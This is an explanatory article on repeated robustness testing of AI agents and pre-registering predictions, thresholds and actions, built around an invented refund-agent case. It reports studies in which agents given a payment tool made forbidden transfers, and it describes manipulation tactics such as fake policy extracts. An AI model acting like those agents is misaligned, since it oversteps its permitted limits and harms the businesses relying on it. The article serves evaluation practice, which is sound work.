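# Repeated robustness testing of AI systems and the registration of expected results

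## What robustness testing is, and why one test is not enough

Robustness is how far an AI system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs, users, attackers or operating conditions vary. A robustness test deliberately introduces such variation and measures how often the behaviour stays acceptable. Developers use these tests when deciding whether to release a system, and legislators have begun to require robustness explicitly. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and maintain it throughout the system's life. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act gives no measure or passing score, which leaves open what providers should test and how well a system must do.

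A test result describes one system, on one set of cases, at one time. AI systems usually change soon afterwards, as vendors replace the underlying model and engineers edit the system's instructions and connect it to new software. The public also finds new ways to use and abuse the system. Testers therefore have to repeat the test, but people who have already seen a result can easily adjust their account of what they were looking for. Medicine and psychology addressed the same problem with pre-registration, a time-stamped record, made before anyone sees the results, of what researchers will test, how they will analyse it and what they expect.

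### Robustness of what, and to what

The US standards institute NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), uses an international standard's definition of robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This definition is too general to test directly. Tamponi and colleagues break it into two questions: which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), ask for a full claim that names the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for passing. For example, an image classifier might have to keep a stated minimum accuracy under visual noise of a stated severity, but passing that test would provide no evidence about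 how it performs in fog.

Stability alone is also not enough for choosing a system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the robustness of agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools as well as write text. Its score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.90, and one that drops from 50% to 49% scores 0.98. The ratio separates robustness from raw ability, which is useful to researchers, but a company choosing between the two would still want the first agent because it is more accurate even under changed conditions.

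Changes in conditions come in three main kinds. The first is ordinary variation between one request and the next, such as when one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan", or when a database returns its columns in a new order. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models five rewordings of each task, and separately introduced tool faults and changed data formats. Most models handled the faults and format changes well. They differed much more in how well they handled rewording, even though it seems a milder disturbance.

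A shift in use changes the whole population of requests. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where unfamiliar inputs arrive but the right answers follow the same rule; label shift, where the same kinds of case arrive in new proportions; and concept drift, where the rule changes, as when a shop rewrites its returns policy. Much of the literature, including Tamponi and colleagues, groups ordinary variation and shifts in use under "natural" robustness. The distinction is useful for repeated testing because a tester can sample ordinary variation on the day of the test, while a shift in use mostly happens later.

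In a deliberate attack, someone chooses inputs to make the system fail. Testers describe the attacker in a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Average pass rates are a poor guide to the risk of such attacks. If one phrasing in a thousand gets past an agent's rules, an ordinary customer will almost never use one, but an attacker who can make 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of finding one.

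### One agent through a year

In an invented but typical case, an online retailer tests a customer-service agent on 500 simulated conversations in January. The agent passes 414 of 450 routine requests (92%) and 26 of 50 disputed refunds (52%), for a total of 440 of 500 (88%). These results apply to the system under test, which is the exact configuration, including model version, prompts, tools, data sources, filters and permissions.

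In March the vendor replaces the model. The retailer reruns the test and gets 89%, but every individual pass in the January record is now in doubt. A regression is behaviour that was acceptable in an earlier version and is not in a later one, and a steady average can hide many of them. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked each of three successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times per question. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 1.9 percentage points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the items, with its chance of passing down by at least 20 points. The retailer's partial refund case could have regressed in the same way.

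In June an engineer adds a line to the prompt asking for shorter replies. The edit puts in doubt any result that depended on the agent explaining itself or reasoning at length, and a narrow set of tests may not recheck those results. Anthropic had this problem in April 2026 with its coding product, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added word limits to the system prompt after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Users complained of worse results that spring, for this and two other reasons. When Anthropic then removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the word limits four days after shipping them.

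In January the agent could only write about refunds, so its clean record of refusing improper ones covers only what it wrote. In September it gets a payment tool. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares how models given a $1,000 limit per transfer behaved with and without a working transfer tool. Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rule without the tool, but with it the model attempted or made forbidden transfers in 63% of plain scenarios and 85% of those that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. The size of this increase deserves some caution, because the experiment covers two older open-weight models and a single task, and a model without a tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. Newer systems show a change in the same direction. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study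 of models that handle images as well as text, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them.

In November the retailer opens a marketplace for second-hand goods, which brings in a new kind of user, though nobody has changed the agent. This is drift, a change over time in a deployed system's inputs or behaviour. If disputed refunds grow from 10% of conversations to 40%, the overall pass rate falls from 88% to 76%, even if the pass rate in each category is the same as in January.

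The rates within each category may not hold either, because simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real ones. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for user personalities that made an agent fail while leaving its task solvable. GPT-5.4's average score fell in all 12 settings tested, from 78.4% to 71.6% in retail and from 81.5% to 56.2% in telecoms support. Because the search selected for difficult users, these falls better indicate how far scores can drop than how far they would drop with an average new customer.

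By December, both the system's configuration and its customers have changed, so the January figure no longer describes the system in use. Retest triggers are events that require a new evaluation, and a careful retailer would have listed the model update, the prompt edit, the new tool and the new market as triggers in advance.

### Reading a result after seeing it

Each retest gives the team a new result to explain. In January the agent scored 88%. Suppose that managers had talked of 90% in meetings but had written nothing down. After seeing the result, they could respond in any of three ways, with no change in the agent's behavior. They could decide that 85% was always enough. They could remove the disputed refunds, arguing that a human handles most of those anyway, and report 92%. Or they could count as passes the 15 of the 60 failures in which the agent reached the right outcome and only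 left out a required summary, which would give 91%.

This is post hoc interpretation, which means choosing the measure, analysis, threshold or explanation after seeing the results. It need not be dishonest, and each of the managers' decisions has a respectable argument behind it, but nobody would have looked for those arguments if the agent had scored 93%. The choice of measure can also decide the conclusion. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on instruction following, the newer model was 3.9 points worse under strict scoring and 0.04 points worse under looser scoring that did not penalize formatting.

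Selective reporting is the common practice of publishing only the outcomes that came out well. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to it.

P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until one gives a statistically significant result. By convention, a result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If the retailer compares two equally good prompts on 20 independent categories of request, the probability that at least one category shows a "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

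Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting an explanation found in the data as though it had been predicted. The retailer's team would be HARKing if it noticed that the agent did well with Spanish speakers and then wrote up the exercise as a test of Spanish. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) distinguishes this from a fishing expedition, in which the researcher keeps the hypothesis and looks for data that agree with it.

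AI evaluation offers unusual room for all of this because tests are so easy to rerun. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one. That may be ordinary development work, but the researcher may also have chosen the prompt because it produced the expected pattern. The same paper warns about refused and malformed responses, which an evaluator can exclude, retry or count as failures, with quite different totals. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a further risk, that developers will repair the system itself until it passes. Tests are meant to lead to repairs, but once developers have tuned an agent on a set of cases, a good score on those cases is no longer independent evidence.

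Exploring the data is still legitimate. Statisticians call an analysis confirmatory if the researcher fixed it before seeing the results and exploratory if they chose it afterwards. An exploratory finding is a reason to run another test, and it misleads only when someone presents it as confirmatory.

### Where pre-registration comes from

Pre-registration lets readers tell the two apart. Researchers record their hypotheses, design and analysis on a platform that stamps the date, follow the plan as closely as they can, and report every deviation from it.

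The practice spread first in medicine. Researchers set up the earliest trial registries in the 1960s to help recruit patients, according to Søgaard and colleagues, and the public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. The decisive push came in September 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would refuse unregistered trials. Trials recruiting after 1 July 2005 had to be registered by the time the first patient enrolled. The editors wanted to counter selective reporting and the tendency of negative results to go unpublished, according to an editorial from the time, *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research*. *Evidence of selective reporting bias in hematology journals* reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the rule and 22,714 a month after it took effect. In 2007, a US law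 made registration compulsory for trials that support drug approvals.

Psychology followed, though a parapsychology journal had introduced a form of pre-registration in the 1970s to make its protocols more rigorous. Mainstream psychologists paid little attention to it. In 2011 a leading psychology journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that appeared to support psychic ability. Critics objected to selective reporting and to post hoc analyses presented as confirmatory. According to *Registered reports*, some commentators observed that much of ordinary behavioural science was open to the same complaints. One response was the registered report, in which, before the experiment takes place, a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the results.

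Preregistration reached machine learning last. A workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS conference reviewed experimental protocols before results existed, according to *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), and van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer proposed the practice for language technology in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021). Adoption has been slow, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues did not require preregistration. Søgaard and colleagues also raise a practical obstacle. A clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registering, just before the first patient joins, whereas language researchers mostly reuse existing data and can look at it before they register.

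Testers can get round this obstacle by registering a test of a model before it is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its data, settings, exclusion rules and measures in March 2026, after a pilot on 14 models, and then applied them to six models released later. The retailer could do the same before each model update. Medicine and psychology have the longest record of how well registration restrains people in practice.

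### Four things to fix in advance

A team that registers a test can commit itself to a prediction, an acceptance threshold, an analysis plan and an action for each result. A prediction, or expected outcome, is what the team thinks will happen. An acceptance threshold is the result the system must reach before the team releases it or keeps it in use. People often confuse the two. Suppose the retailer predicts a result of 90% to 93% and requires at least 85%. A result of 88% would mean that the agent is good enough, but that the team understands it less well than it thought. If the team had predicted 80% to 84%, a result of 84% would have matched the prediction and still blocked the release.

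A team bases its prediction on earlier results and what it knows has changed, but it sets its threshold according to the harm a failure would do. The payment tool is therefore a good reason to raise the threshold, even if the team expects the same pass rate as before. If the team doesn't write down both numbers, it can miss its prediction and then claim that it expected the threshold of 85% all along.

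The analysis plan specifies which cases count, how many times to run each one, how to treat refusals, and whether to score strictly or loosely. The team can still report more than one measure. Xu and Wu treat strict scoring as primary but publish the loose scores beside it, so readers can see that the newer model's decline is almost entirely in exact compliance with the instructions.

The action is the easiest part to leave out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the decision criteria before any decision about deployment, along with the categories of harm, the sampling strategy and the failure rates the test should be able to detect. For the retailer, a result below 85%, or a single unauthorised payment, might mean that the agent stays switched off. Between 85% and 90%, the agent goes live while someone finds out why the prediction failed. A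 result above 93% also deserves investigation, because it contradicts the prediction too and may come from a fault in the test.

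## Defining the system and the claim to be tested

Before the retailer registers a prediction or a threshold, it has to decide what the number will describe. Whether "the agent is robust" is true might depend on the prompt, or on whether the customers are patient or angry. The four-part claim that Owotogbe and colleagues ask for removes most of this ambiguity, but testers should also name the scoring method, because two graders can give the same conversations quite different scores.

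### From a vague claim to a testable one

Suppose the retailer wants to claim that its agent "copes well with customers who demand improper refunds". No test could show this to be false. A testable version would be:

> Configuration 14, as recorded on 12 January, violates the written returns policy by promising a forbidden refund in at most 2% of conversations with simulated customers. These customers ask for such a refund in English, give a false reason and repeat the demand up to five times. Version 3 of the grader checks each conversation against the policy and counts any such promise as a failure, even if the agent later withdraws it.

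This wording establishes in advance what counts as a failure, which the team would otherwise decide after seeing the results. If the agent promises a refund and takes it back two messages later, a team that has just missed its target could easily decide that no harm was done. Under this wording, the promise counts as a failure because the customer might hold the retailer to it.

An agent that refused every refund would still satisfy this claim. The retailer therefore needs a second claim, for instance that the agent wrongly turns down at most 5% of valid requests, and should test both on the same configuration. Otherwise an engineer could fix one problem by causing the other.

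The stated conditions exclude customers who write in Spanish and attackers who try to overwrite the agent's instructions. The retailer can test those under separate claims, because a claim about attacks needs a threat model and probably a much lower tolerated failure rate.

The 2% is also an average across all the false reasons customers give, so the rate for one reason could be much higher. Suppose the simulated customers use ten false reasons, each in 50 conversations, and the agent fails in ten of the 500 conversations. If all ten failures involve the same reason, the agent gives way to that reason 20% of the time, and customers may well tell each other about it. The retailer could add a limit for each reason.

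The retailer also has to state how it will count repeated runs. If the agent fails a particular case 10% of the time and the retailer runs that case five times, the expected failure rate is 10%, but the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The average failure rate suits a claim about ordinary service. Where one failure would be expensive, the retailer may prefer to count a case as failed if any of the five runs fails.

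### Official guidance

Two official documents cover this kind of work, though neither is mainly about robustness. One is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises outside evaluators who run existing automated tests to establish first why they are testing, then exactly what they are measuring, and then whether the chosen test measures it. The second step includes writing down what the definition leaves out and measuring any components separately. "Handling refunds well", for example, combines knowing the policy, checking the order and resisting pressure, and a single score would mix up the three.

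The International Network also considers preregistration best practice. Under its guidance, evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing. The guidance excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but for the additional problems that agents raise, it refers readers to other work, including that of Rabanser and colleagues.

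The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the current version is the initial public draft of 30 January 2026, on which NIST invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It concentrates on what models can do, though NIST notes that many of the practices also suit properties such as robustness.

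Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on research by Rabanser and colleagues, argues that NIST should make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs per test item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want a requirement because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One might fail on the same refund cases every time, which gives an engineer something to fix, while the other fails on different cases in each run. The researchers are surely right about tests of robustness, since a single run cannot tell these two agents apart.

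### The record that makes a later test comparable

The label "Configuration 14" is useful in the retailer's claim only if someone can find out a year later what the configuration contained. The International Network tells evaluators to record the model version, its provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, and the settings for prompts, output and scoring. It also tells them to keep full logs, including those of any model that acts as a grader. An agent needs a longer record because it also has tools, permissions, data sources and usually a scaffold, the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls.

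| Item | What to record | Why a later test needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and the company serving it | Providers can serve the same model with different capabilities |
| Prompts | Full text of the system prompt and all templates | One added line can change behaviour |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool and its version, and what the agent may read, change or spend | New permissions make new failures possible |
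| Data sources | Dated copies of the returns policy and the test orders | The correct answer may depend on them |
| Scaffold and filters | Code version, sequence of model calls, filters on input and output | The model may receive a different question from the one in the test set |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, output limit, number of runs | They affect both the score and the noise |
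| Test cases | Version of the set, and the model and prompt behind the simulated customers | An update could make the customers easier or harder to deal with |
| Grader | Model version, instructions, and rules for refusals and malformed answers | A new grader can change the score on its own |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The International Network points out that setting it to zero does not guarantee identical answers, because other sources of variation remain, such as how a provider groups requests for processing. So even with a perfect record, the retailer could repeat a test under the same conditions and get different responses.

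The test needs version numbers too. The network suggests numbers with three parts: the first changes when the design changes significantly, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. If January's score came from version 1.2 and March's from version 2.0, readers would know not to put the two on the same chart without an explanation.

The International Network says that scoring should always stay the same, but prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out how well each can perform. When the vendor replaces the model in March, the retailer could keep the old prompt to see whether the update has damaged the service, or rewrite it to see how good the service could become. Only the first test isolates the effect of the update. If the retailer rewrites the prompt, it should use a separate set of cases to do so, and not use the final test set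 until the prompt is finished.

Sometimes the grader has to change too, for instance because its vendor has withdrawn the old model. The retailer can then run the new grader on the saved conversations from January. The conversations haven't changed, so any change in their scores comes from the grading.

### *Safety Under Scaffolding*

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much a scaffold can change a model's scores on safety tests. The study covered the February 2026 versions of six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Gringras registered the experiment on the Open Science Framework, a public research platform, before collecting the data.

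Each model was tested on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for endorsing common misconceptions, and a third set for sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with the user's opinions. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The first three used multiple-choice questions.

The models answered each question directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, a model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, here a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls (the "workers") answer the parts, and a final call combines their answers.

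Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. The largest exclusion shows the value of recording which model actually answered. In the sycophancy test, 2,000 responses meant to come from Gemini 3 Pro came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, so the study has no sycophancy results for Gemini.

Across the four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds stayed within 2 points of the direct score. Gringras had registered 2 points as the equivalence margin, the largest difference that would count as unimportant.

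The results don't show that these two scaffolds are harmless, because only four of their eight pairings with a benchmark met the same 2-point margin. For example, the critic in the multi-agent scaffold raised the average TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points, but GPT-5.2 lost 11.9 points on BBQ.

Much of the map-reduce fall seems to come from the model usually failing to pass the answer options to the workers when it split up a multiple-choice question. Gringras inspected the calls for 150 questions and found signs of answer options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five of the inputs to each of the three workers. The workers were in effect answering an open question, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice between A, B and C.

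To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. The change recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may also have helped. The missing options therefore probably explain much of the loss for most of the models, but not all of it. Longer reasoning is a less likely cause, because asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points in a separate check.

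Real customers seldom give an agent lettered answers to choose from, so the 7.3 points are a poor estimate of how map-reduce would affect customer service. But a scaffold could still leave out other information the model needs. If the retailer's scaffold passed on a refund request without the date of purchase, the model could apply the returns policy faithfully and still get the answer wrong, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

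The effect of map-reduce differed widely between models, even where the average barely changed. On sycophancy, the average score changed by only 0.4 points. But the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%. In an exploratory analysis, Gringras found that Opus 4.6 had copied the user's politics, values or opinions into its sub-questions for half of the items, and Llama 4 for a quarter. This may partly explain the difference, though the analysis cannot show that the copying caused it. A company that swapped one model for the other inside the same scaffold would have learned almost nothing useful from the average.

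### How the format and the grader affect the score

A smaller experiment in the same study gave five of the models 220 questions in two formats, with and without answer options. Gringras froze the design before collecting the data but treats the results as exploratory.

| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
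| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The gaps range from about 5 to 20 points, and their direction varies. The format also changed which model came first on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus 4.6 won by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models wrote their own answers.

Some of these gaps may come partly from the grading rather than the models' behaviour. A program matched the multiple-choice answers against a key, whereas a language model judged the open-ended ones, and a lenient judge would widen some of the gaps. Gringras had a language model audit 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers, and it found no lenient verdicts, but the sample is small, and blinded human grading would be much better evidence. The retailer would face the same uncertainty if it changed both the format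 and the grader between two tests, so it should change them one at a time.

Even the same judge can be slightly inconsistent. Gringras used the study's main judge again to rescore failed judgments, and a planned check on 10,870 existing labels found that 98.3% stayed the same. The 1.7% that changed would hardly affect a 7-point difference, but could matter a good deal for the retailer's claim, which allows failures in only 2% of conversations.

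Independent researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on its exact figures. It has one author, who built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving out Opus 4.6 reduces the map-reduce fall from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding holds, but Gringras acknowledges that the software could have favoured Opus 4.6 in less visible ways. The scaffolds are also much simpler than most commercial ones and can't search or retrieve from outside sources. The benchmarks are proxies for safety and don't measure whether a model would help with a cyberattack or deceive its developers, so the study provides no evidence on how a scaffold would affect those behaviours.

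### Deviations and failed predictions

Because Gringras registered a plan, readers can see where the study departed from it. The paper's log lists nine deviations and marks four as resolved, meaning the current analysis follows the plan on those points. One of the four had seriously affected the results. The plan called for a language model to judge whether answers to XSTest and OR-Bench were refusals, but an earlier version of the paper searched for keywords instead. With keywords, DeepSeek appeared to have become 14.2 points worse on one exploratory measure, whereas the registered judge showed a 3.6-point improvement. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The plan had set the scoring method before anybody knew the results, though it didn't prevent the mistake.

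The study deviated from its registered plan in five other ways. Gringras changed the main statistical model, added Mistral as a sixth AI model, limited the main analysis to the shorter versions of the test prompts, and ran fewer alternative analyses than planned. The fifth deviation was an error in the software settings, which limited the scaffolded responses to 1,024 tokens (the units of text that models process) instead of the registered 2,048. This may have affected the results, since 519 of the 625 empty responses that the study excluded had reached the output limit. Readers can account for this only because the paper reports both the planned and actual limits.

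A follow-up experiment, registered separately, departed further from its plan. The plan called for new questions, but Gringras reused 600 from the main study and did not run the registered statistical tests. The paper therefore rightly presents those results as descriptive.

Gringras had also registered four predictions about particular benchmarks, and only one held up. As predicted, the multi-agent scaffold reduced sycophancy, by 2.1 points. Gringras also expected scaffolds to make models answer "unknown" more often when a BBQ question lacked the necessary information, but this happened with the multi-agent scaffold and not with ReAct. The expected increase in refusals of harmless requests was too small to distinguish from chance, at 32.0% against 30.9%. The clearest failure was on TruthfulQA, where Gringras had predicted no change but the score under map-reduce fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.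 Without the registration, Gringras could easily have presented that fall as an obvious consequence of splitting up the questions.

The original registered plan mistakenly included 500 items labelled "sycophancy" that asked about facts, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. The items came from a collection that Anthropic had generated with a language model. A model could answer all of them correctly and still agree with everything its users said. After noticing the error, Gringras added 500 items that put social pressure on the model, recorded the change in an addendum, and kept the original set as a check on factual recall. The addendum came after data collection had begun, so the sycophancy results are somewhat weaker confirmatory evidence than the results for the benchmarks in the original plan.

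A time stamp proves when someone chose a test, but not that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. The International Network advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible before adopting a benchmark. The retailer could do this in an afternoon by having someone who did not write the cases read a few dozen of the simulated conversations and check that the customer in each one is asking for a refund that the policy forbids.

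## Writing down the expected outcome before the test

Three of Gringras's four predictions failed, and readers can see this because the registered plan was specific enough for the results to contradict it. Many plans are too vague for this, and a team can file one with a valid time stamp and still explain any result afterwards. The retailer has to decide what to write down, how to word it, and how to prove to an outsider that it wrote the plan before testing the model its vendor will ship in March.

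### PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) describes a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations that includes registration. The protocol adapts the structure of CRISP-DM, a procedure for data-mining projects from the late 1990s, and is intended mainly for small and medium-sized teams without an established testing routine.

The protocol has six phases. In phase 1, the team states why it is running the evaluation and turns that purpose into technical objectives. For example, to answer "can we release this agent?", it might measure the rate of a defined failure. It also lists its budget, risks and assumptions. In phase 2, it chooses its test methods and specifies the analysis. It has to justify each choice, and a benchmark's popularity is not a sufficient reason to use it. In phase 3, the team writes a project plan, which colleagues review, and at step 3.2 it submits everything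 so far to a time-stamped repository. It collects the data in phase 4 and analyzes them in phase 5. In phase 6, it draws conclusions and reviews how the evaluation went, and at step 6.4 it files a final report that documents and explains every deviation from the registered plan.

Carro and colleagues treat deviations as completely acceptable if the team explains them clearly. That seems right for methods, since a team may discover during the test that a tool is broken. It is too lenient for the acceptance threshold, because a team that has just missed it can always explain why a lower one would have been better. The retailer could allow explained changes to methods but apply any new threshold only from the next test.

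A team that wants to predict a number also needs to adjust the order of the phases. PREP-Eval places pilot tests in phase 4, after registration, but a pilot is often the best basis for a prediction. The retailer should run a pilot before registration, on cases it will not use again.

When a team repeats evaluations at checkpoints, Carro and colleagues suggest deciding at the start which tests will track progress during development and which it will keep for the final version. The retailer's engineers could then run a development set after every prompt edit without using the release set. Engineers learn which cases failed in each release test, which weakens the separation over time, so the release set will need new cases from time to time.

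Carro and colleagues also say that the protocol is poorly suited to evaluations on very short timelines and to routine ones with settled methods and decision criteria. A regression suite, the fixed set of tests that a team reruns after each change, is routine in this sense, and a six-phase plan is too much work for a one-line prompt edit. A sensible compromise would be to register the suite and its decision rules once, then add a dated entry before each run that gives the new configuration and the predicted result.

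The paper works through six examples. Five apply the protocol to studies that had already been finished without it: a search for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods, a study of fairness between AI agents, a customer-service agent called CHOPS, an automated red-teaming method, and a study of metacognition in language models. The sixth is a hypothetical choice between two face-recognition systems. The examples show what a completed plan looks like, but they provide no evidence that registering one changes how evaluators behave.

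In the CHOPS example, which is the closest to the retailer's case, the success criterion is that the measurements should reliably show whether the new design beats older ones on performance and cost. The example doesn't include a prediction of how accurate the agent will be. PREP-Eval's task lists include success criteria and an analysis plan but also lack a separate entry for the predicted result, so a team that wants one has to add it.

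### An expectation that can fail

The simplest useful prediction is a value with a range. A single value is too strict, because even if the agent's true failure rate were exactly 1.5%, a test of 2,000 cases would produce exactly 30 failures only about 7% of the time. A range of 0% to 20% is too wide, because almost any result would fall within it. The team should also state how confident it is in the range. If it registers many 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the result. A much higher share would mean that its ranges are too wide.

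Sometimes a team knows too little to predict a value but can still predict a direction, such as fewer failures than the previous version. This is a weaker prediction, because a coin toss would be right about half the time. A more specific prediction is harder to get right by luck. If the retailer predicts which of ten manipulation tactics will cause the most failures, a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right.

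Comparison with a simple baseline guards against predictions that are correct but uninformative. For the retailer, the obvious baseline is the current configuration on the same cases. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, shows how to make such a comparison strict. Under the *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) rule, the evaluator registers the smallest gain that would be useful, δ, and accepts an improvement only if

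LCB[μ(new) − μ(baseline)] ≥ δ

where μ is the average score and LCB is the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference. Suppose the new agent fails 1.0 percentage point less often than the old one, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points, and the retailer had set δ at 0.5. The improvement is probably real, but the retailer hasn't shown that it is large enough to matter.

Finally, the action to take for each possible result should be written down before the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, has a related rule that a developer must at least state what results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. The standard's stated reason is that developers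 have an incentive to change their criteria after seeing the results.

| Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|
| The agent should resist manipulation well. | The agent fails in 1.5% of 2,000 cases, with a 90% range of 0.8% to 2.5%. |
| We expect an improvement. | The agent fails less often than Configuration 14 on the same cases, by at least 0.5 points at the lower end of the 95% interval. |
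| Results may vary between tactics. | Claims that a manager has approved the refund cause more failures than any other tactic. |
| We will exclude invalid runs. | We rerun a conversation once if a technical fault cuts it short, and count a second fault as a failure. |
| We will review any concerning results. | Above 3%, we do not release the agent. |

### A registration for the refund agent

In early March the retailer prepares to test Configuration 15, which combines the vendor's new model with the existing prompts. The test covers customers who try to manipulate the agent into promising a refund the policy forbids. Its ten tactics include altering the purchase date, pasting in a fake policy extract and claiming a manager has already agreed.

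| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| System under test | Configuration 15: the vendor's March model, with the prompts, data sources, filters and permissions of Configuration 14 |
| Cases | 2,000 simulated conversations, one run each, with 200 for each of ten tactics; no engineer who works on the agent has seen them |
| Failure | The agent promises a forbidden refund, even if it later withdraws the promise; version 3 of the grader decides |
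| Faulty runs | One rerun after a technical fault; a second fault counts as a failure |
| Prediction | 1.5% (30 failures), with a 90% range of 0.8% to 2.5% (16 to 50 failures) |
| Baseline | Configuration 14 on the same cases in the same week; the team expects Configuration 15 to fail less often |
| Acceptance threshold | No release above 3% (more than 60 failures) |
| Second requirement | On 500 valid requests, the agent wrongly refuses at most 5% |
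| Below 0.8% | Hold the release and check the test |
| 0.8% to 2.5% | Release |
| Above 2.5%, up to 3% | Release to a tenth of customers and find out why the prediction failed |
| Above 3% | Send disputed refunds to human staff; repair the agent and register a new test |

The prediction comes from a pilot in which Configuration 14 failed 9 of 500 separate cases, or 1.8%. The vendor reports that the new model follows instructions better, so the team expects a slightly lower rate. If the true rate were 1.5%, chance alone would usually produce a result between about 1% and 2%. The registered range is wider because the team is also unsure of the true rate.

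The retailer based the threshold on its estimate of what forbidden promises would cost. The January claim allowed a failure rate of only 2%, but it covered customers who merely gave a false reason and repeated themselves. The new cases are harder and much rarer in real life, so the retailer accepts a higher failure rate on them.

### What to conclude from 2%, 4% and 0.2%

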